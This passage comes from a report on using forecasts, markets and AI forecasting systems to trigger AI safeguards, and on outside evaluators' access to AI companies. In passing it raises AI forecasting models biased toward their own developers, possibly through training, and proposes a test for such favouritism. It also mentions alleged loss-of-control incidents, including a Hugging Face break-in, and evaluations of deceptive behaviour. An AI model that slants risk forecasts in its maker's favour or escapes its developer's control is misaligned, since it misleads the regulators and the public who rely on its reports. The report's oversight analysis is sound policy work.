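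A developer could remove the contradiction in the first example by using a lottery to decide whether to impose safeguards, with the chance rising steadily from zero at a forecast of 4% to 100% at a forecast of 6%. The only correct forecast would then be about 5.1%, and the developer would impose safeguards 55% of the time. But readers would learn very little about the danger from that forecast. If the risk without safeguards were 50% instead of 10%, the only correct forecast would be 5.8%.

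### Asking about a world without safeguards

The usual solution is to ask for a conditional forecast of how likely the harm is if the developer adds no safeguards. In the first example the answer is 10%, whatever the developer does next. The biology and worm panels answered questions of roughly this form. Like other conditional forecasts, these can mislead, since a developer may leave safeguards off because it already knows that its model is harmless.

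The trigger also lets forecasters influence whether their forecast is scored. When the forecast exceeds 5%, the developer adds the safeguards, so nobody sees what would have happened without them and the forecast can't be scored.

How forecasters use that influence depends on how they are paid. Suppose a single forecaster starts with $100 and loses $100 times the Brier score, but loses nothing if the question goes unscored. Someone who believes the risk is 3% expects to lose $2.91 by saying so and nothing by saying 6%, which leaves the question unscored. Exaggerating the risk is the safest choice, especially for a forecaster who knows little. If unscored forecasters instead receive nothing, someone who believes the risk is 10% gets nothing for an honest answer, which leaves the question unscored, and an average of $90.75 for saying 5%.

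A payment between these extremes works better. If unscored forecasters get $95.25, the expected earnings of someone who believes and answers exactly 5%, a person who believes 10% does best by answering above the limit, and a person who believes 3% does best by telling the truth. The trigger then fires when it should. But forecasters have no reason to be precise above the limit, because answers of 6% and 60% earn the same. The incentives are also small. The person who believes 3% earns an average of only $1.84 more by being honest than by answering above the limit, which would hardly matter to anyone with a stake in the release.

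### Decision markets

The economist Robin Hanson proposed decision markets in 1999, which consist of one prediction market for each possible action. The decision maker compares the forecasts, picks an action and cancels the bets on the others.

In 2010 Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm showed that markets whose forecasts determine which action is taken don't reward honesty as ordinary prediction markets do. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) illustrates the problem with a company choosing between solar and wind energy. The market gives solar a two-thirds chance of making a profit and wind two-fifths. The last expert to trade agrees about wind but thinks solar has only a one-third chance. An honest report would make the company choose wind, and the expert would earn nothing, because the market already had wind right. If the expert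 instead reports solar honestly but claims that wind cannot make a profit, the company chooses solar, which the expert considers the worse investment, and the expert is rewarded for correcting the solar forecast.

Chen and colleagues prove that the only general cure in a market is to give every action some chance of happening. Imagine two experts who disagree only about an action that the company will never take. Any report earns both of them the same payment, so no payment scheme can make each of them prefer the truth. If every action has some chance, the organiser can restore the incentive with a simple correction:

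payment = ordinary score / probability of the action taken

If an action has a 1% chance of being chosen, a forecast of its result is scored about once in a hundred times, but that score is multiplied by 100. On average, experts earn what they would if the result of every action could be observed. Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. Students will prepare for all the questions if any of them might be marked and those less likely to be marked carry more weight.

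According to *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021), forecasters don't need to know the exact decision rule as long as they trust that every action has some chance of being chosen. That makes the scheme easier to run, but it also makes it depend entirely on that trust.

### Whether anyone would accept a lottery over safeguards

Applying this solution to a safety policy would mean occasionally releasing a model without the safeguards that the forecast calls for. In the biology panel's influenza scenario, protections cut the yearly risk of a major epidemic from 1.25% to 0.4%. Skipping them 1% of the time would add 0.0085 percentage points to the yearly risk. That is 8.5 expected deaths a year at 100,000 deaths per epidemic, and more than 200 at Righetti's figure of 2.5 million. Regulators would find it hard to defend those deaths as a way to keep forecasters honest.

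Few people would believe a promise to follow the lottery, either. Chen and colleagues call this kind of commitment "possibly noncredible". If the lottery chose to release a model that everybody considered dangerous, the developer or the government would almost certainly overrule it, and forecasters who expected this would have no reason to be careful. A lottery that sometimes adds safeguards is more acceptable, because unneeded safeguards waste only money and time. But its results would show the model's risk with safeguards, and the trigger depends on the risk without them.

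Chen and colleagues offer an alternative that needs no lottery. The decision maker asks one expert to recommend an action and pays the expert a share of the result, such as a percentage of the profit from the solar or wind investment. Suppose a harm would cost $1 billion, and safeguards costing $31 million would cut its probability from 10% to 1%. An expert who bears one ten-thousandth of all the costs expects to lose $10,000 if the developer goes without safeguards and $4,100 if it adds them, so the expert will recommend the safeguards.

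This works for a single expert, and Chen and colleagues left open the extension to several. The expert must also be able to pay. For a harm of $100 billion, the same share would be $10 million, and a smaller share would make the expert's income depend very little on the cost of the safeguards. The method gives the developer a recommendation without reasons, so a company that disliked the advice would have little to examine.

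Laboratory trials can replace part of the lottery. The novices in Active Site's trial used models without safety classifiers, so an organiser can score a forecast of such a trial's result whether or not the developer later adds safeguards to its product.

### When one price has two meanings

Markets face a related difficulty even if traders are perfectly informed. Consider a contract that pays one dollar if a harm occurs, with no condition attached. A regulator wants safeguards whenever the risk without them exceeds 5%, and the safeguards remove nine-tenths of the risk. Traders know this and price the contract accordingly:

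| Risk without safeguards | What the regulator wants to do | Price of the contract |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | nothing | 1 cent |
| 2% | nothing | 2 cents |
| 10% | require safeguards | 1 cent |
| 20% | require safeguards | 2 cents |

A price could be one cent because the model is fairly harmless, or because it is dangerous and traders expect the regulator to deal with it. *Market-Based Corrective Actions* (Bond, Goldstein and Prescott, 2009) analyses this problem for people who act on a company's share price, such as a board deciding whether to replace its chief executive. A middling share price could mean that the chief executive is adequate, or that they are bad and the board is about to act.

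Their main result is that the decision maker needs information of its own. In the table's example, the two risks that share a price are closest together at the limit, where 0.5% and just over 5% both give a price of half a cent. These risks are about 4.5 percentage points apart, so if the regulator's own estimate is never off by more than half that, about 2.25 points, it can always tell which risk the price reflects. If its errors can be larger, it can't always act as it would wish.

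If the regulator's own information is too poor, there may be no consistent price, which Bond and colleagues interpret as a breakdown of trade. If it is only just good enough, the market may settle on prices that lead the regulator to act too often or too seldom, depending on the kind of security it watches. These problems arise even though Bond and colleagues assume that traders know the truth exactly. A market therefore can't replace the regulator's own tests, which weakens the case for using one as a substitute for tests of the AI model that outsiders can't run.

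A mechanical trigger makes matters worse in one respect. Bond and colleagues consider a decision maker who commits in advance to act on the price alone. Two risk levels can then never share a price, because a shared price would lead to the same action, and under the same action different risks have different prices. This rules out the pattern in the table. In that example, the regulator would have to take the wrong action over a range of risks at least 4.5 percentage points wide, for instance by requiring safeguards for every model, including those with a risk below 5%. However, the commitment does ensure that a price exists.

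They also examine two remedies. A regulator that publishes its own estimate prevents the market from settling on the wrong prices, but it still needs good information, and companies may give it less access if they know it will publish. A second contract that pays out if the regulator intervenes solves the problem however little the regulator knows. When the harm contract costs one cent, the risk without safeguards must be 10% if the intervention contract costs nearly a dollar, and 1% if it costs almost nothing. This remedy works only if everybody can verify whether the regulator acted and somebody trades honestly in both markets. The second market also gives a manipulator another price to push.

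A panel can do something similar without a market by estimating the risk both with and without safeguards. Its estimates could be useful even if members received no financial reward, though they would then have no financial incentive to be accurate.

### Why informed traders may stay away

Bond and Goldstein (2009), in *Using Market Prices as a Guide for Government Intervention*, describe another problem. When a government acts on a price, traders may have less reason to trade on what they know. Suppose the harm contract costs two cents, and a trader discovers that the risk is 10%. Without any trigger, the trader would expect to gain eight cents on each contract. But if the trader's purchases push the price high enough to trigger safeguards, the risk falls to 1% and the trader expects to lose a cent on each. The trader does better to buy only a few contracts, or none, so the market loses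 information about the danger when it is needed to trigger safeguards.

### Two prices or none

Some banks issue bonds that turn into shares automatically when the bank is in trouble. If the bank's share price triggers the conversion, the result resembles the examples at the start of the section. Suppose the bonds convert when the price falls below $10, and conversion takes $2 a share from existing shareholders. If the shares would be worth $11 without conversion, a price of $11 is consistent because the bonds don't convert, and a price of $9 is also consistent because they do and shareholders lose $2. Now suppose conversion gives shareholders $2 a share instead, and the shares would be worth $9 without it. No price is consistent, because at $9 the bonds convert, which makes the shares worth $11, and at $11 they don't convert, which leaves the shares worth $9.

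Suresh Sundaresan and Zhenyu Wang concluded in 2015 that a share price has a unique value only if conversion transfers nothing between the two groups of investors. Pennacchi and Tchistyi (2019), in *On Equilibrium When Contingent Capital Has a Market Trigger*, found an error in the proof. A conversion that penalises shareholders can also give a unique price. The two possible prices described above arise in models with a single moment of trading or no uncertainty, and the problem can disappear when people trade continuously and the bank's value changes unpredictably.

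The correction is less helpful for safeguards than for banks because it concerns actions that push a price further in the direction it was already moving, such as a penalty on shareholders when their shares are falling. Safeguards push the other way. A rising forecast of harm leads to an action that reduces the harm, and in this case there is no right price.

*Contingent Capital* (Prescott, 2011) finds that models of price triggers commonly have several equilibrium prices or none, and it summarises market experiments that show the same problems. The experiments concerned bank securities, so they don't show how often a trigger for AI safeguards would have these problems.

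### Paying for answers that nobody can check

If a question will never have an answer, an organiser can still pay forecasters by comparing them with one another. There are three main proposals for doing this.

**Reciprocal scoring** has two separate groups answer the same question. Each person tries to predict the other group's median and earns more the closer they get. If the other group is competent and trying to be accurate, the best way to predict its median is usually to estimate the truth. Ezra Karger, Joshua Monrad, Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock tested the method in 2021 on questions whose answers could be checked. Its forecasts were about as accurate as those made under ordinary scoring, and both sets were more accurate than those of a group without such incentives. They also used the method to estimate the effects of Covid-19 policies, which nobody could score directly.

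The groups must not communicate, and nothing should lead them to the same wrong answer. If both had read GovAI's briefing on worms, for example, each could expect the other to repeat the briefing's assumptions. The organiser must also assign people to the groups at random. If the groups were the two sides of the adversarial collaboration, the sceptics would earn most by answering 20% and the concerned participants by answering 0.12%.

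The more serious weakness is that someone with inside knowledge of AI tests, as Donoughe had during the biology survey, would lose money under reciprocal scoring by answering truthfully, because the other group would not share that knowledge. The method rewards forecasters for knowing what informed people generally think, so it is poorly suited to finding out what one outsider has noticed that others have missed.

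The **Bayesian truth serum**, which the psychologist Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, asks people for their own answer and for the share of other people who will give each answer. It then rewards answers that are more common than the panel predicted:

score for an answer = ln(actual share / predicted share)

Suppose 30% of a panel says a model could help an amateur write a working exploit, but the panel predicted on average that 20% would say so. Those who said yes score ln(0.30/0.20) = 0.41, and those who said no score ln(0.70/0.80) = −0.13. People also earn points for predicting the shares accurately. The method assumes that people who hold an opinion treat it as evidence that others hold it too, and so expect it to be more common than other people do.

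Honesty is the best strategy if the panel is large, everyone else is honest, and members start from the same beliefs and differ only in the evidence they have seen. Panels on AI risk probably fail the last condition, because even before seeing any evidence their members disagree about how fast the world changes. In 2012 Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Prelec used the method in a survey of about 2,000 psychologists on questionable research practices. Those told that a donation to charity would depend on their truthfulness admitted to more of these practices. This is encouraging evidence about honesty, but the psychologists knew what they had done, while a forecaster can be honest about an epidemic in 2028 and still be wrong.

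A **self-resolving market** scores forecasts against its own final forecast instead of the outcome. In the version Siddarth Srinivasan, Karger and Yiling Chen proposed in 2023, people forecast one after another, and the market may end at random after each forecast. The last few people get a fixed fee. Everyone else earns money for moving the forecast towards the final one and loses money for moving it away. With a logarithmic score, someone who raises a forecast from 10% to 20% earns 0.3 × ln(2) + 0.7 × ln(0.8/0.9) ≈ 0.13 if the market ends at 30%.

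The final forecast can be used in place of the truth because later forecasters have seen more of the evidence. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen proved that honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by lying if everyone else is honest. They assume that forecasters reason perfectly and that each has separate evidence. The proof doesn't rule out other equilibria or show how real traders would behave.

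Even ordinary markets can be slow to correct manipulation. The effect of Rasooly and Rozzi's small trades on Manifold was still visible after 60 days. In a normal market, a manipulator expects to lose money when the outcome is known. In a self-resolving market, the manipulator profits if other traders follow the push and the market ends there. A developer could then lower the forecast of harm from its own model without losing money.

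### If the forecast only obliges a test

Many of these difficulties arise because the safeguard changes the event people are forecasting. Testing a model, by contrast, leaves it unchanged. Bond and colleagues show that if an action doesn't raise the value of the security at the point where the decision maker would want to act, the price reveals everything, however poor the decision maker's own information. A rule that only obliges a developer to test nearly meets this condition.

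A bad test result would probably lead to safeguards, so traders pricing a contract on harm would allow for their effect. The contract should therefore be about the test itself, such as whether the model will solve at least half of a fixed set of hacking tasks.

A question about a test result can be scored only if somebody runs the test, so forecasters could still avoid a score by keeping their forecasts low. Choosing some models for testing by lottery would address this with little extra work, although nobody would accept a lottery for safeguards. The developer could test every model whose forecast exceeds the limit and a random one in ten of the others, and the organiser could multiply the scores from the random tests by ten. If 20 models a year had low forecasts, the developer would run two extra tests on average. The random tests would put nobody in greater danger and would show how often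 models with low forecasts have a dangerous ability.

Forecasts that oblige a developer to prepare are also easier to score. Building safeguards early does little to change when a capability arrives, unless the work takes people or computing power away from training, so a forecast of the arrival date can be checked whether or not it prompts the developer to prepare. It should be checked against a fixed test rather than the developer's own declaration, which extra testing can make more likely, as in the example with two right answers.

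A developer that expects its model to fail would still gain from a low forecast, because it would cut the chance of a test from certainty to one in ten. Raising that chance would add only a modest cost, so a regulator that suspected manipulation could insist on a one-in-three chance.

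## AI systems as independent forecasters

AI forecasting systems can answer questions that markets rarely cover, and much faster than a human panel can. By late 2026 the best systems were about as accurate as leading human forecasters on questions that resolve within months. They have no comparable record of forecasting disasters, and most run on models made by the companies whose safeguards their forecasts might trigger.

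### How a system makes a forecast

A typical system puts a general-purpose model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, through a fixed research routine. In July 2026 the start-up Cassi AI had the top AI system on ForecastBench, a running comparison of AI and human forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes how it works:

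1. A model splits the question into smaller ones and writes search queries.
2. The system retrieves recent documents and discards irrelevant ones.
3. Several models each make a forecast.
4. Another model reviews their reasoning and gives the final probability.

Simpler systems run the same model several times and take the mean or median forecast. Some start-ups have models from different companies research parts of the question and debate the answer. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that debate between different models improves accuracy, but debate between copies of one model does not.

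The research routine makes a moderate difference. Astral Codex Ten estimated in November that general models used alone were about six months behind the specialised systems. AI systems' larger advantage over people is speed. According to a Hindustan Times article, superforecasters can charge more than $10,000 for a forecast and take a week, while the start-up FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes.

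### How accurate they are

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which has dataset questions about regularly published figures such as share prices, and market questions from sites such as Polymarket and Metaculus. In July the institute reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The *p*-value for the gap was 0.41 for Cassi's system and between 0.14 and 0.16 for the entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. These results are consistent with equal accuracy, but a somewhat less accurate forecaster could easily have produced them too.

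In September an AI system became the first to win the Metaculus Cup, a four-month forecasting contest with hundreds of entrants. Other AI systems came second and fifth. The winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it, and beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them. But the human entrants were not necessarily the best forecasters available. Telling the Future (2026), a newsletter whose author works with one of the start-ups, compares such results to exhibition matches.

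Metaculus runs a stricter comparison, a series that sets a team of its professional forecasters against a team of the best AI systems. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, reports the latest result. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals won.

| Tournament | AI team's average score per question |
|---|---|
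| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer gap is far too small to show which team was better (*p* = 0.935), but four of the ten professionals individually beat every AI system. All these questions resolved within months, so the series provides little evidence about the accuracy of forecasts for 2030.

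### What ForecastBench measures

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the claim of parity. In *Not So Fast*, it objects that the human forecasts come from a single exercise in 2024, when superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their answers. They normally update more often and work in teams, which research has found to beat individuals. The AI systems also answered later questions, so the institute has to adjust the scores for difficulty. The institute acknowledges that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time, and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

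For safeguard triggers, Good Judgment's most important objection is that AI systems may be copying market prices. ForecastBench shows forecasters the current market price, and the answers of GPT-4.5, an earlier model, had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) recalculated the scores on market questions for August. Of the forecasters with enough resolved questions to test, 442 did worse than the price they were given, and none did better after an adjustment for the number of forecasters tested. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. On these questions, parity may therefore mean that neither added much information to the market price.

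Good Judgment has a commercial interest in this dispute, but the objection holds for human forecasters as well. It matters because someone can cheaply manipulate the price in a small market, and a system that copied the price would copy the manipulation. A regulator that wants an AI forecast as a check on a market should keep the market's price out of the system's search results.

### What a trigger could gain

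Unlike human panellists, who tire and remember their earlier answers, an AI system can answer the same question afresh every day and estimate hundreds of quantities in a risk model such as SaferAI's. An organiser can also remove one piece of evidence and ask again to see how much the estimate changes. If the estimate of cyber risk depends mostly on one test score, the developer should repeat that test more carefully.

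Low cost also helps people who want to influence the forecast. A company could privately test several versions of a press release on the same system and publish the one that produces the lowest estimate. Someone could also publish misleading pages for the system to find. An organiser can make this harder by keeping the exact instructions secret and saving every document the system used, so that others can check them later.

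Organisers can also test the systems on questions about the past. They could give one only documents from before July 2025, ask when OpenAI would declare a model Critical in cybersecurity, and compare its answer with the Metaculus forecast and the actual date. But a newer model may have learned the answer in training. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) cites research showing that telling a model to forget later events does not reproduce real ignorance of them. An older model avoids this problem, but the test then measures only the older model's ability. Search results can also leak the answer, for example through a page that was updated later. For this reason, *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of earlier analyses, treats claims of parity with superforecasters as unreliable when they rest on past questions.

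### A simulated panel on cyber risk

*Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) replaces the human experts in the Delphi method with language models. One model plays five roles, including malware analyst and threat intelligence analyst, and a model also mediates between the two rounds. The process takes minutes instead of months. Lorenz and Fritz ran it with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1.

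Nobody can look up the true probability that a criminal group will write working malware, so Lorenz and Fritz first tested the panels on benchmark scores, which they could check. They took published results from three cybersecurity benchmarks, hid one AI system's score at a time, and asked the panel to estimate it from the other scores and descriptions of the systems. The correlation between estimated and actual scores was between 0.87 and 0.95. On one benchmark, using the average score for each type of task gave 0.79. When the researchers hid the names of the systems and the benchmark, the correlation fell, to around zero on Cybench.

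These are good results for a fairly easy problem. The panel filled a gap in a table of known scores, while a trigger requires estimating what attackers would do. A high correlation also does not show that the estimates were accurate, since a panel that overestimated every score by 20 points could still have a correlation of 1.

Lorenz and Fritz then put SaferAI's questions about malware and Cybench puzzles to the simulated panels, and compared the answers with those of two human panels from an earlier SaferAI study. The two human panels differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. GPT-5.1's panel was only 5 points from the higher of them, and so at least 11.6 points from the other. Claude Opus 4.1's estimates were higher still, 12.8 points from the higher human panel. When expert panels disagree this much, matching one of them is weak evidence of accuracy. Whether a 50% trigger fires could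 also depend on which company's model an organiser chose.

Giving the simulated experts different roles made little difference. When Lorenz and Fritz gave all five the role of superforecaster, the estimates changed by 3 points for GPT-5.1 and 1.9 for Opus 4.1. They conclude that the Delphi procedure accounts for most of the accuracy. But the result fits equally well with the underlying model determining the answer, in which case the panel is closer to one expert than to five. Lorenz and Fritz recommend the method as a complement to human experts on high-stakes questions.

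### Weekly forecasts of disaster

The Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), the public dashboard that Harford wrote about, on 11 September 2026. It also covers epidemics and cyberattacks. According to *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), the forecasts run weekly, and each model chooses its own web searches and submits its probabilities with a short explanation and its main sources.

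The institute picks the four models with the highest scores on an index of general ability, with no more than one from each model family, and publishes the median. At the launch they were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 from Anthropic. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives their first results beside those of its monthly expert panel, which had answered a similar question in May and June:

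| AI-caused catastrophe killing at least 10% of humanity | AI models | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| By 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| By 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |

The models are more pessimistic than the experts, and nothing in their record shows which group is closer to the truth. The two sets of forecasts are also not fully independent, because the models could find the experts' published figures online.

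A trigger can also be unstable if its limit is close to the current estimate. The dashboard's 2050 figure was 6% on 10 September, but Harford put it below 5% on 23 September. If a weekly update caused the difference, a trigger at 5% would have fired at launch and lapsed within two weeks. A rule could avoid this by requiring the median to stay above the limit for several updates in a row.

AIRO also asks each model how the risk would change if AI progressed faster than the model had forecast. When the models assumed a score at the 75th percentile of their own forecasts for March 2027, their estimates of a catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, which would raise a 0.47% estimate to about 0.67%. A developer could attach this kind of figure to a capability threshold if the models were good at conditional questions.

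### Where the record runs out

About a year before Astral Codex Ten's November article, the institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The researchers interviewed for the article thought the systems were still worse than superforecasters at conditional questions, but expected them to improve gradually. The institute is building a new test of how well AI systems answer these questions.

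In theory, AI could reduce the confusion between conditional and causal forecasts that affected the biology survey. A forecaster who answered separately for fast and slow AI progress could see whether passing the virology test made any difference at either pace. Ten yes-or-no factors produce 1,024 combinations, too many for a human panel but not for an AI system. To test such answers, the institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what happens.

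AI forecasters have also underestimated AI. In the summer of 2026, both they and the best human forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, famous questions in mathematics, within the year. Astral Codex Ten counts this among a series of forecasts that were too low. Asking a system to assume fast progress does not help much, because it then raises its estimates on every AI question without working out the consequences.

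Forecasts of rare disasters are even harder to test. The institute's systems can produce thousands of forecasts, but there are few epidemics to score them against. Late in 2026, Metaculus released Autocast, a tool that will forecast almost anything. In *A New AI Forecasting Tool, BAAJA, and Spanish Elections*, Hanania discusses it with a Metaculus director, and one of their questions is whether AI will kill 80% of humanity by 2100. Autocast gives a number whether a question resembles ones it has answered well or has no precedent.

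Averaging many runs of the same AI system does not remove errors that every run shares. If the errors of separate runs have a correlation of 0.9, the average of a thousand runs still has about 95% of the typical error of a single run. A thousand nearly identical answers can therefore look like a strong consensus while providing little more information than one answer.

### Whether the forecaster is independent

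GPT-6 Astra, the model that OpenAI rated Critical in cybersecurity, is one of AIRO's four forecasters. This kind of overlap is likely because AIRO picks the most capable models, which are also the most likely to need safeguards. ForecastBench has the same problem, since xAI and Google DeepMind submitted two of the leading systems. A start-up that builds its own research routine still depends on such a company if it uses that company's model.

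The developer of an AI model could influence the model's forecasts. Training might make the model understate risks from the developer's products, even if nobody intended that. The developer could also replace the model with a new version, withdraw access, or make it refuse detailed questions about weapons and hacking. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the developer may also see the questions.

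The published AIRO figures show no sign of favouritism so far. For 2050, Astra gave the highest estimate, 7.5%, and Opus 5 the lowest, 1.5%. The median was 6%, which is the average of the middle two forecasts, so Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.5 Pro must both have given at least 4.5%. Anthropic's two models therefore differed by a factor of three or more, while Fable 5.1 was fairly close to both of OpenAI's. But these questions concern AI in general, and a bias would be more likely to appear when a forecast could delay a particular company's product.

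An organiser could test for that cheaply by asking models from two companies, A and B, the same question about each company, such as whether its systems will cause a serious security breach this year:

favouritism = (A's model on B − A's model on A) + (B's model on A − B's model on B)

If OpenAI's model gives 4% for OpenAI and 8% for Anthropic, while Anthropic's gives 7% for OpenAI and 5% for Anthropic, the models' forecasts are 4 and 2 percentage points higher for the rival company than for their own makers, so the result is 6 points. A result well above zero over many questions would show that the models tend to favour their own makers. To find out which model was responsible, the organiser would need to compare the forecasts with what happened.

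Mixing models from several developers limits how far any one company can shift the forecast if each company has only one vote. AIRO allows one model per family, so a company with two families can have two models. If both of OpenAI's models forecast 0% and both of Anthropic's forecast 6%, the median would be 3%. With five models from five companies, one forecasting 0% and four forecasting 6%, the median would stay at 6%. Mixing would not remove a bias that all the companies share, and each would gain from lighter safeguards across the industry.

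It also helps less with ordinary mistakes than the number of models suggests. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) cites research finding that the forecasts of the leading models can be highly correlated, so the most accurate models do not necessarily make the best combination. For the average of two unbiased forecasts with typical errors σ₁ and σ₂ and correlation ρ,

typical error = ½ √(σ₁² + σ₂² + 2ρσ₁σ₂)

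Two models that each have an error of 1 and a correlation of 0.9 with each other have a combined error of 0.97. Replacing one of them with a model that has an error of 1.3 but a correlation of 0.1 with the other lowers the combined error to 0.86.

This is a reason to include open-weight models, which a developer publishes for anyone to run, even when they are less accurate. They also solve several problems of control, because an outside body can run one on its own computers, keep the questions private, and use the same version for as long as the trigger is in force. But the company that trained an open model may have its own safeguards at stake, and the model may share errors with the others because it learned from much of the same text. Variety is also not enough by itself. In the summer Metaculus tournament, a team of all 274 AI systems scored −12.08 against the professionals, far behind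 the team of the ten best systems.

A forecasting model that is kept fixed goes out of date, and a company has more time to learn how to influence it. An outside body could run a fixed open model alongside newer models from several companies, and require the developer to test its model if the forecast from either the fixed model or the newer ones passed the limit. This would lead to some unnecessary tests, but a company would have to lower both forecasts to avoid testing.

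## What outsiders can see and what power present rules give them

An outside body that runs its own forecasting system controls the model and the questions, but neither that system nor a human panel has access to an AI company's internal information. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began giving outside evaluators such access. These evaluators have seen evidence that no forecaster had, but they can publish only part of it, and neither company has promised to act on their conclusions.

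### What the developer knows

Someone trying to predict when a model will cross a threshold would most like to know four things that developers usually keep to themselves:

- which models the company already uses internally
- how those models score on the company's own tests
- what the company plans to train next, and with how much computing power
- what has gone wrong so far

When OpenAI raised the alarm about Astra in August 2026, a panel assessing the company's most capable model would have had to rely on evidence from GPT-5.6 Sol, a much weaker model that METR had evaluated in June. OpenAI's staff worked with Astra for more than three weeks before the company announced its release.

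Forecasting skill can't make up for missing evidence of this kind. Suppose a panel has good reason to estimate a 30% chance that an unreleased model is over a threshold. The developer has run a test that is positive for 90% of models over the threshold and 10% of models under it. A positive result raises the probability to 79%, and a negative one lowers it to 4.5%. Someone who knows the result can expect a Brier score of about 0.08, while a perfectly calibrated panel that doesn't know it can expect no better than 0.21. If a rule required action at 50%, the panel would never call for action in such cases. Someone who knew the result would call for it in about a third of them and be right about four times out of five.

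Outsiders lack some quite ordinary evidence. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 relied on internal tests of AI research ability, internal monitoring for signs that research was speeding up, and a staff survey on the use of its models. Later in the year METR saw much more. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German reprint of METR's findings, lists measurements from several stages of training, the computing power Anthropic gave each stage, test results for internal models, and the company's forecasts of how future models would score. Anthropic therefore already makes the kind of forecast an outside panel would make, with better information, and outsiders cannot score it.

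Incidents matter because forecasters often start from how frequently something has happened. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November, and that the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. That is an allegation, and the incidents may differ greatly in seriousness. Suppose one in fifty does serious damage. A forecaster who knows of four incidents a year would put the chance of at least one serious case in the next year at about 8%, while one who knows of 80 a year would put it at about 80%.

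Testing a finished model does not close this gap. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face incident arose much earlier in development than when outsiders usually got access. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, adds that many risks depend on the company's controls, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model. A panel that sees only released products would have to guess at those controls.

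### Ways to share the evidence

Publishing everything would be dangerous. A security specialist judging Astra might have wanted to see the two previously unknown browser flaws it used, but anyone who saw them could have attacked Chrome users until Google fixed them. Similarly, the transcript that best shows a model helping with a virus is also a set of instructions. Companies also have commercial reasons for secrecy. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists details of computing power and training as examples of commercially sensitive information.

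A developer can publish summary figures instead. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an autumn update on how much of the company's research AI does, the estimated share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and the share of four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%. Such figures reveal little about how the models work, and a panel could extend the trend or consider what it implies for a threshold. OpenAI argues that the law should require companies to report them.

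Summaries also leave out a lot. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run models, so the overall success rate depends on the mix of tasks. OpenAI chose the tasks and estimated the success rates, so a panel that relied on the summary would repeat any mistakes in those choices or estimates, just as a panel that relied on the GovAI briefing would have repeated its assumptions about worms.

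Another option is a vetted panel whose members see the evidence under a confidentiality agreement. A larger panel gives a more stable median but is more likely to leak. If each member independently had a 1% chance of leaking something, a panel of six would have about a 6% chance of a leak, and a panel of 77, the size of the one that forecast the laboratory trial, about a 54% chance. Members could also trade on what they see.

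Confidentiality can also cover the panel's forecast. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published summary. A forecast cannot serve as a trigger if the developer can withhold it. A developer could fix this fairly simply by agreeing in advance to publish the panel's probability, whatever it is, while keeping the evidence secret. The trigger needs only that number, and attackers and competitors would learn very little from a figure such as 35%.

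The third option is to place evaluators inside the company, with access similar to an employee's. Embedded evaluators, as the industry calls them, would seldom need to take dangerous material out of the building, and they could ask for evidence that the company had not thought to offer.

### What came of the September pledges

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to embed independent evaluators in his company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same. At the end of that month both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that included a commitment to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators.

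Anthropic moved first, giving six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a syndicated Reuters report. Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture remain off limits. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic worries that the architecture could leak because evaluators may also work for other companies. METR prevents colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects from seeing what the team learns.

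These terms were a large change, because Anthropic could previously veto METR's reviews. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under the old terms, using only the company's internal report. Anthropic could have blocked publication or removed any part, but it removed nothing. Under the new terms, it can't veto METR's findings but can require redactions in narrow categories. METR may object publicly without revealing what it had to leave out.

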